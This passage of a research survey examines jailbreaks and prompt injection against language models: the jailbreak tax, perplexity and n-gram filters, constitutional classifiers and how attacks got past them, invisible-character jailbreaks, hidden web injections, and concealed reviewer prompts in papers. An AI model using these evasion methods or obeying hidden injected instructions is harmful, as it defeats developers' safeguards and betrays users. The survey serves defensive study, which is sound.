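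They solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. In some experiments, they told or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used the safety training it already had and reworded school arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as bombs, with the numbers unchanged. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax:

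$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share it answers correctly under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it does not refuse. Because refusals are excluded, the tax does not measure how often a jailbreak works.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely. PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with sample conversations where the assistant complies, reduced accuracy only slightly but worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. PAIR and a related method, TAP, got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the worst loss of accuracy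 in that experiment was 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The tax was also no smaller in the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length.

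The two studies used different attacks as well as different models. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from methods where one language model rewrites the prompt for another, which can damage the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which leave the question recoverable by a model that decodes well enough. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The later result therefore does not show that a rewriting attack like PAIR would cause only small losses with a strong model. But an attacker who can choose any input has no reason to pick a method that causes large losses.

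Zhu and colleagues also tested boundary point jailbreaking against the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges. This attack automatically searches for a string of text to put in front of a question. On the three models with this protection, 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifier. On the harmless test questions, the string reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% when the model reasoned at length. Making the string better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. The string leaves the question itself unchanged, which may be why the model can answer so well.

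The losses were larger for questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. The study covers only one company's models and assumes results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe, and the results for the strongest attack support this advice.

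### Limits that remain

A user with no input constraint still has to work within the product. Carlini and colleagues write the full input to a chatbot as

$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},$$

where the bars mean that the parts follow one another. The user controls only *X*. The application supplies the earlier conversation and the markers that show who is speaking, including the one after his message that tells the model to begin its answer. He therefore can't write the last thing the model reads, and an attack is much easier for someone who can.

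The strictness of this limit depends on the interface. In one jailbreak from Zhu and colleagues' collection, the user writes the opening of the model's answer, which is possible only if the interface accepts it. In another, the user imitates the speaker markers with similar-looking characters. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can write the entire input, including the markers. They can also retrain the model, which Rando and colleagues give as one reason these attackers are stronger than those in image research.

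The context window limits how long the input can be. This matters for attacks that need long inputs, such as many-shot jailbreaking, for which Nikolić and colleagues used up to 200 sample conversations, but it has little effect on short prompts. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using it would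 need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. These figures assume an attacker with little skill, and an expert could probably do better. They also cover only the initial search, since someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or give it to others.

Account monitoring comes closest to making stealth necessary. A developer who reads or automatically scans conversations is an observer, and a ban can stop an attack that takes many attempts. FAR.AI describes an attacker who tries one model after another until he gives up, finds a weak one or draws enough attention for security staff to catch him. If suspicious messages lead to bans, a user who needs the same account for months must make his messages look ordinary, which moves him into the non-suspicious class. Patrolling guards have the same effect on the banned group trying to get past face-recognition cameras.

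A ban does less to stop a user who needs only one answer and doesn't care about the account. He may already have the answer by the time the developer bans him, and the developer can't take it back the way a bank can reverse a payment. A ban is also less effective if he can easily open another account, and the developer can't ban him at all if he runs the model himself.

None of the works cited here measures how often bans stop jailbreakers or how quickly providers impose them. Boundary point jailbreaking would be a good test, because the search improves its string by trying many versions against the classifier, and the early versions presumably trigger it. Zhu and colleagues ran the search as employees of the company that operates the classifier, so their success rates don't show whether an outsider's account would have lasted long enough to finish the search.

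### Invisible text in the attacker's own session

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an invisible jailbreak, though invisibility seems pointless if the user has no need for stealth. The jailbreak is made of variation selectors, special characters that change the appearance of the character before them. For example, a variation selector can turn a plain tick into a coloured emoji. After an ordinary letter it displays nothing, but the model still receives it, usually as three or four tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

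Gao and colleagues added 800 of these characters to the end of a harmful question, or 1,200 for Llama 3.1 8B. A search program repeatedly changed ten neighbouring characters at random and kept each change that made the model more likely to begin its answer with a compliant word such as "Sure". The program then reused successful results as starting points for the questions on which it had failed.

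The experiment tested 50 harmful questions on four small open models, and an attack counted as successful only if a judge model scored the answer 10 out of 10.

| Model | Question alone | Random invisible characters | Optimised invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

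Invisible characters clearly affect these models, but that doesn't give the user a reason to prefer them to visible text. Visible attacks in the same comparison reached 100% success on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral. Restricting the attack to invisible characters also made the search harder, because each character produces a fixed block of several tokens and the program cannot adjust those tokens one at a time. A user who can send anything would use whichever method worked, and could combine visible and invisible text.

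The disguise also leaves the harmful request visible. The prompt looks exactly like the original question, which in one example plainly asks for instructions for breaking into a company's network. A moderator who read it on a screen would see what the user wanted, but not how he got the model to comply. Hiding the method might delay a fix, which could matter to someone who hopes to keep using it, but it wouldn't protect his account. A program that inspects the characters themselves would also find hundreds of unusual ones.

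An invisible attack makes more sense if someone else sends the prompt. Variation selectors survive copying and pasting, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking prompt and wait for other people to use it. Carlini and colleagues mention an honest user who copies malicious data from an attacker. But in that case the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party.

Gao and colleagues' best answer is that their method also works for prompt injection. They took 50 examples in which a user wants the model to judge the sentiment of a text and an attacker wants it to check for spam instead. With the invisible characters added, all four models carried out the attacker's task every time. An attacker might gain something from hiding text in this setting, but the experiment did not hide the instruction itself. In the example they print, the instruction to abandon the user's task is visible,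 and only the characters that make the model obey it are invisible.

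## When a filter limits the attacker's text

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in his own session can type anything, because no other person has to accept the message. The developer can limit this by running a program that checks each message before it reaches the chatbot and rejects some. Xu and colleagues call this a pre-filter defence and note that it usually relies on an auxiliary classifier or hand-written rules. The program is an observer, and it adds an input constraint that was not part of the user's situation.

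In the earlier notation, the user was looking for any input *x* in *A*, the set of model inputs that produce the behaviour he wants. Let *F* be the set of messages that the filter passes. He now needs

$$x \in A \cap F.$$

The filter protects the model to the extent that *F* excludes the members of *A* that an attacker could find. But *F* also excludes some messages from honest users.

In Gilmer and colleagues' spam example, the filter was the system under attack. Here the filter protects another system, so it could count either as a limit on the attacker or as part of the target. If researchers treat it as a limit, they can hold it fixed and compare attacks under it, as they did with the norm ball for images.

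### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text was to the model on average. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Fluent English scores low and gibberish scores high.

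This made perplexity an obvious defence against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses a model's internals to search for a string to add to a forbidden request. The strings usually look like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas produced 1,407 prompts with such strings and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, often with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. The attacks were longer because each contained a full request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 genuine machine-generated attacks in their test set, but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks because their perplexity was similar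 to that of ordinary text.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used each model to measure the perplexity of its own input. They set the threshold at the highest score of any harmful request in a standard collection, so those requests passed on their own and only an added string could trigger the filter. A second filter checked the text in windows of ten tokens. On five small open models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed either filter. But on average the first filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%, which they considered too many to refuse. They suggested passing flagged messages to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

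Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and had the search program optimize for both low perplexity and a successful jailbreak. The program had difficulty achieving both. At the setting where 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, the attack worked about as often as sending the request with no attack. The best variant they report succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. They attributed the difficulty to the search programs then available, and left open whether better programs would overcome it.

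Later work refined the method and confirmed its main weakness. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual tokens to which the model assigned low probability instead of scoring a whole prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter may add almost no computation, because a model calculates these probabilities anyway.

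### A fixed limit based on word counts

Jain and colleagues thought that attackers on language models gain little from making an attack invisible, because people do not check the inputs. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also track computing effort but add a limit on the text. They argue that perplexity already constrained attacks in practice, because filters used it and many attacks aimed for fluent text. However, perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, and it is hard to see why a text received its score.

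Boreiko and colleagues therefore replaced the language model with a table of counts. From one trillion tokens of text, they counted how often each token follows each other token, which gives a probability for every two-token transition. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the message. Eight tokens contain seven transitions, so the perplexity of a window is

$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8) = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

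A window fails if its score is above 38,276, a threshold chosen to let 99.9% of ordinary text through.

Suppose that six of the seven transitions have a probability of 1/100 and the other has a probability of 1/10⁹, perhaps because the writer used a rare surname. The score is

$$\left(100^6 \times 10^9\right)^{1/7} = \left(10^{21}\right)^{1/7} = 1{,}000,$$

and the window passes easily. Now suppose that three transitions have a probability of 1/100 and four have a probability of 1/10⁷:

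$$\left(100^3 \times (10^7)^4\right)^{1/7} = \left(10^{34}\right)^{1/7} \approx 72{,}000.$$

This window fails, although none of its transitions is as rare as the surname. The filter allows an isolated rare transition but not several close together. A window fails when the product of its seven probabilities is less than about 10⁻³².

Boreiko and colleagues tested three main kinds of attack on ten language models. Random search repeatedly changes a string and keeps the changes that help. GCG uses gradients to guide its search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The filter reduced the success of the unadapted search attacks to about zero, so the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter and measured them again.

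| Attack | Average success before adaptation, without the filter | Average success after adaptation, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gradient search | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The small drop shows that many attacks can still succeed within the limit. Someone who looked only at the unadapted attacks would have concluded that the filter had solved the problem. The filter did not reduce PAIR's success rate, presumably because its prompts were already fluent, so its low score reflects the attack's weakness against these models. Even when the text had to be fluent, random search still succeeded about six times as often as PAIR.

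The results are less informative about how much the filter hinders an attacker. A success rate does not show how much longer the adapted search took, and an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, or can't adapt, would still fail. The threshold was also lenient, rejecting only one ordinary text in a thousand. Boreiko and colleagues considered a stricter one that limits the attacker more but rejects one ordinary text in twenty.

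Boreiko and colleagues compared a filter that uses a table of two-token counts with one that uses perplexity from a language model, and the attack success rate was 0.62 with either. Two-token counts can't show whether a sentence makes sense, but this result suggests that the weakness lies in using predictability as the limit rather than in how they measured it. It also suggests that the attacker in Jain and colleagues' study failed mainly because of the search program, although the two studies used different filters and thresholds.

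### Odd to a filter or odd to a person

Alon and Kamfonas suggest that perplexity detects GCG because it resembles a human sense of what real text looks like. The resemblance is weak for small changes. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
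| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Reversing the verdict less than doubles the score, while adding one letter makes it almost eight times as high. A reader would probably see the third sentence as a harmless typo, but a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject it. That threshold is almost exactly the one that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas when they used perplexity alone.

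A filter that rejects unusual text can block most of what people write in some languages. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 0.3% of English text and 68.7% of Finnish text, presumably because Finnish was rare in the text they counted. Most of the rejected Finnish messages would look normal to a Finnish reader. How often a filter blocks honest users therefore depends heavily on their topic and language, which an average rejection rate may not show.

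The opposite error, where a perplexity filter passes a message that a person would flag, is more useful to an attacker. Jailbreaks written by people often ask the model to play a character who ignores the model's rules, and few ordinary users write at that length or in that tone. A moderator would probably be suspicious immediately, but each sentence is grammatical and has low perplexity.

People miss some manipulations as well. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined ways to alter a language model's answers so that another model would rate them higher. Sixteen annotators with relevant expertise, who knew about the possible attacks, tried to pick out the altered answers. They flagged 95% to 100% of the answers with inserted stock phrases and about half of those that an attack had made longer. With the subtlest method, they flagged 14%, hardly more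 than the 12% of unaltered answers flagged by mistake. People who weren't looking for manipulation would presumably have noticed less.

An attacker who has to get past a perplexity filter doesn't belong to the non-suspicious class, which requires the input to look ordinary to a human. If no person reads his messages, they can be strange in any way the filter doesn't measure. If a moderator also reads them, they must both pass the filter and look ordinary to the moderator.

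### Filters trained to recognise harm

A perplexity filter doesn't detect what the user wants, so a plain, fluent request for help with a weapon passes, and the model has to refuse it. A learned classifier can instead allow only messages it classifies as harmless. This restricts the attacker more directly, because the model can't answer a question it can't interpret, and a good classifier may be able to interpret any question the model can.

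*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and block. A language model then generates examples of both. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and add attacks based on known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on the resulting examples.

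One classifier reads the user's input. It blocks harmful requests, as well as attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the input. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and stops it if it starts to look harmful. Only the first filters inputs, but the second also affects which inputs the attacker chooses, because it restricts what he can receive.

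Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No reported method got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, and none got fully detailed answers to more than five.

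The prototype achieved this with a limit so tight that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too much for a commercial product, so the result shows what a learned filter can do when refusing honest users is given little weight. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists were affected more than the average user.

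Sharma and colleagues also tested each part of the system on a sample of prompts from the contest. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. If so, the limit also weakened attacks that it failed to block.

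Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing of the older design did turn up universal jailbreaks. Four methods answered all eight questions in a new test with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Part of the problem was that one classifier saw only the question and the other saw only the answer. The researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. With *G(x)* for the model's answer, *V* for the answers it should never give and *E* for the exchanges that the classifier passes, the attacker now needs

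$$G(x) \in V \quad \text{and} \quad (x, G(x)) \in E.$$

When a filter reads the question and answer together, an innocent-looking question no longer helps the attacker if the answer reveals its purpose, nor does a coded answer if the question explains the code.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on about 10% for closer inspection. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. This very simple classifier reads internal activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

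Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
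| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure. Whether refusals improved, and by how much, depends on which figure the final system's 0.05% is compared with. The paper's introduction compares it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but in the paper's own measurements the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

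The results favour the final system over the older design but, despite the number of attempts, don't establish how much safer it is. People spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four. Even at that rate, if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The guarded models, questions and payments also differed between tests.

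Anthropic employees wrote both papers and ran the contests. The closest thing to an independent result is in a footnote about the two-stage cascade, which reports that experts outside the paid programme found several universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, though participants in the programme had found none. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American government AI institutes and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but don't report what those groups found. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a result for Claude Fable 5, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's training.

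### Why a learned limit has no fixed boundary

Anyone with Boreiko and colleagues' table of counts can calculate whether a message is inside their limit, and the result won't change over time. This makes the limit suitable for comparing attacks, even though it offers little protection. A learned filter has no such definition. The constitution describes what the developers want the filter to block, but the filter actually allows whatever the trained network scores below a threshold, including harmful messages that it scores too low. An attacker can therefore target the filter itself with adversarial examples, which get a low score even if a person would recognize them as harmful. Jain and colleagues cite theoretical work implying that a strong detector should be as hard to build as a model that resists the attacks by itself.

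The limit a filter sets can also change. Sharma and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain when a new threat appears. Developers can also shift the threshold to refuse fewer honest users. In the 2026 system, the score depends on the guarded model's activations, so replacing the model changes the limit even if the rules stay the same. The score also depends on the chatbot's answer, which may differ each time it receives the same message, so a message can be inside the limit on one attempt and outside it on the next.

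A message that gets past a filter may fail once the filter is updated, so a measured success rate applies only to one version of the filter, at one threshold, guarding one model. For example, Zhu and colleagues' automated search had a high success rate against Anthropic's classifiers, but that rate may not hold for a version that Anthropic has since retrained on the same attack.

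## Injected instructions the victim cannot see

Unlike a user who jailbreaks a chatbot, a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document often has to worry about human readers, who might delete the text, report it or distrust the model's answer. The attacker can avoid this by hiding the instructions from people while leaving them in the model's input. In the terms used earlier, the attacker keeps the human view acceptable and writes freely in the model view.

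### Three ways to reach only the model

Web pages come with text that the browser doesn't display. The server sends headers that tell the browser how to handle the page, and the page's code can contain programmers' comments, a description for search engines, and structured data such as machine-readable prices. Anyone with the right tool can read this text, but hardly any visitor does. Lan and colleagues put the instructions for their test agent in this kind of text.

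Other text belongs to the displayed page, but its formatting keeps people from seeing it. The letters may be white on white, one pixel high, beyond the edge of the screen, or behind another element.

An attacker can also manipulate individual characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters and characters that look alike, such as the Cyrillic and Latin letters "a".

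| Where the instructions are | Who could still find them | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, comments and metadata | Anyone who opens the page's code or the server's full response | Giving the model only the body of the page |
| Text that the formatting conceals | Anyone who selects the text or converts the file to another format | Giving the model only what the page displays |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | A program that lists the character codes | Deleting or replacing unusual characters |

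The attacker's class depends on who reads the page and what they would do about an odd instruction, not only on where the instruction is hidden.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

The best-known early study of such characters is *Bad Characters* (2021), by Boucher and colleagues. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the attack against automatic fact-checkers, describes an attacker who replaces letters with look-alikes and inserts characters that are invisible, change the direction of the text or delete a neighbouring character. These characters were missing from the models' vocabularies, so a model read an altered word as "unknown" or split it into the wrong pieces. A search program that could only submit text and receive the model's scores looked for the changes, up to a fixed number, that most reduced the correct answer's score. It often altered names and main verbs, which the fact-checkers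 needed to match evidence to a claim.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested the same four kinds of change on source code that GPT models had to interpret. It also explains that one of the characters supports languages written from right to left and another keeps two letters from joining. A filter that deleted all such characters would damage legitimate text in the languages that need them.

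The 2021 attack kept a model from reading a word that a person could read. A hidden injection has to be understood by the model while the victim cannot see it, so the unknown-word failure would not help. Newer models can process characters that older ones couldn't. For example, Gao and colleagues' invisible suffixes reached small open models as ordinary tokens. The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to current models, and none of the works cited here tests invisible or look-alike characters on the strongest models of 2026.

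*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, sent altered messages over SMS and its successor RCS. The invisible characters and look-alikes still arrived intact and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones. The study required each altered message to look like an original, but a real spammer only has to deliver his advertisement, so he is a content-constrained attacker even when he uses invisible characters.

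### A measurement of the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections already on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). An automated search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection found 27,860 matches. They reviewed the matches, partly in groups, and discarded more than half, such as tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

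Site operators had placed the instructions on their own sites in 80.6% of the Common Crawl cases. In another 17.6%, the instructions were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and in only 1.8% were they in comments and other user posts.

The purposes also differ from those in most research on attacks. Khodayari and colleagues counted 8,894 injections meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce junk. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted material, 3,096 tried to expose bots, 1,521 promoted something, and only 13 sought secrets. An injection can have more than one purpose. A site owner who tells scrapers to go away isn't an attacker in the usual sense, but we can still ask who must not see the text, as we would for a thief.

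People mostly copied one another's injections, which followed 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

To find out what a visitor would see, the researchers loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 and inspected each injection in the page itself. They did not test injections in headers, comments, structured data or metadata, which they counted as invisible.

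| Where the injection was | Number | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% |
| Metadata | 221 | 1.4% |
| Page element, not visible | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| Page element, visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Page element, no longer there or page unreachable | 1,669 | 10.8% |

The first four rows add up to 70% of all injections. The paper's list of takeaways gives this figure as a share of the hidden injections, but that doesn't match the counts. Adding the concealed page elements brings the hidden total to almost 88%.

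Visitors may be able to see some of the 2,703 cases classed as concealed. The test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility standard, but many people can read text somewhat below that. It also counted text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor might reach by scrolling. The large share in headers partly reflects the sources, since the researchers searched Censys and Shodan for these phrases.

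Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. But about a third of the injections in page elements were gone by January 2026, unless the sites were showing the automated browser a different page.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs.

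| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8.0% of plain-text injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the injection in 5 of their 800 runs across all four forms.

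The researchers' explanation is that a model can tell from the markup which text the page hides, and that without markup a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. This is plausible, but HTML code and full responses were often too long for a model's context window, which complicates the comparison because a model that fails to answer can't obey the injection. Injections in headers also presumably reached the models only in the full response. Some runs with the other forms would then have tested a page without the injection, which lowers their success rates.

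In six runs, a model warned the user about the injection and followed it anyway.

These rates are for injections people have published, most of which are static text from a few templates. An attacker who tested the wording against a particular model would probably succeed more often. Lan and colleagues' agent followed injected instructions far more often, in a test that made the attack easy.

### What a search for phrases cannot find

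Almost all the search phrases were explicit commands to a machine, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the injections found try to replace the model's task. The search would have missed an injection that reads like a normal product description, because it contains none of these phrases.

This selection also affects the visibility figures. An attacker has more reason to hide an open order to a machine than text that looks harmless, so the finding that 1.5% were visible applies only to overt orders, not to injections of all kinds. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and acknowledge that it also omits images, many pages behind logins, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. Their search may also have missed injections in other languages or in disguised wording. It probably missed phrases broken up by invisible characters too, so the study provides little evidence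 of how common that method is.

In their study of résumés, Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text regardless of what it said. Most of what they found contained no instructions, so a search for instruction phrases would have missed it. The proportion of hidden text that contains instructions could be very different on the web, since job applicants have an obvious reason to add keywords and websites hide a lot of text for innocent reasons, such as closed menus.

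Khodayari and colleagues summarise two field reports that companies published in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. From its own data, Palo Alto Networks described dynamic and obfuscated injections, which a search for fixed phrases could easily miss. Neither report estimates how common injections are, so the 32% rise could be from a very low level.

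### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

Before a conference accepts a research paper, it asks other researchers to review it. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and submit its output as their review, which gives authors a reason to put instructions for the chatbot in the paper.

People were hiding messages to language models before the practice reached academic manuscripts. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025) mentions hidden messages in résumés and a researcher who used one in early 2023 to convince Microsoft's Bing that he was an expert on time travel. The blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the use in manuscripts to a November 2024 Twitter post and a December 2024 paper by Rui Ye and colleagues, both of which warned that it could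 be done. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, one paper posted in December 2024 already had an instruction to AI reviewers in white text at the end of its abstract.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) made the practice public that July. It reported such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before formal review, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three gave the model a detailed outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Some wording was identical across papers, which Lin takes as a sign that authors were copying one another.

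A reviewer reading the PDF could not see the instructions. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that arXiv also lets anyone download a paper's source files, which contain the commands that make the text white and tiny. More careful authors could have deleted the instructions before posting the paper publicly, which is one reason Lin treats 18 as a lower bound.

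The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects that defence because every instruction he found favoured the author, whereas a trap for such reviewers could use a neutral instruction, such as a request to review some other paper.

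The benefit to the authors is less clear. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. He doesn't report that any of the 18 papers received a better review because of its hidden text.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded the same month. ICML's *Publication Ethics* says that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away, but they reported the authors to the ICML board. The statement allows hidden prompts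 that detect reviewers who use AI.

ICML then used that method for its 2026 conference. *Intro LLM Policy* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) announced two sets of rules, one that banned language models from reviewing and one that allowed limited help. The organisers put a hidden instruction in every submitted PDF, telling a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

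*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Many of them were reviewing in return for having their own paper considered, and the conference rejected 497 papers because of the violations. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and people checked every case by hand. The trap caught only careless users, so the 1% doesn't measure how many reviewers broke the rule.

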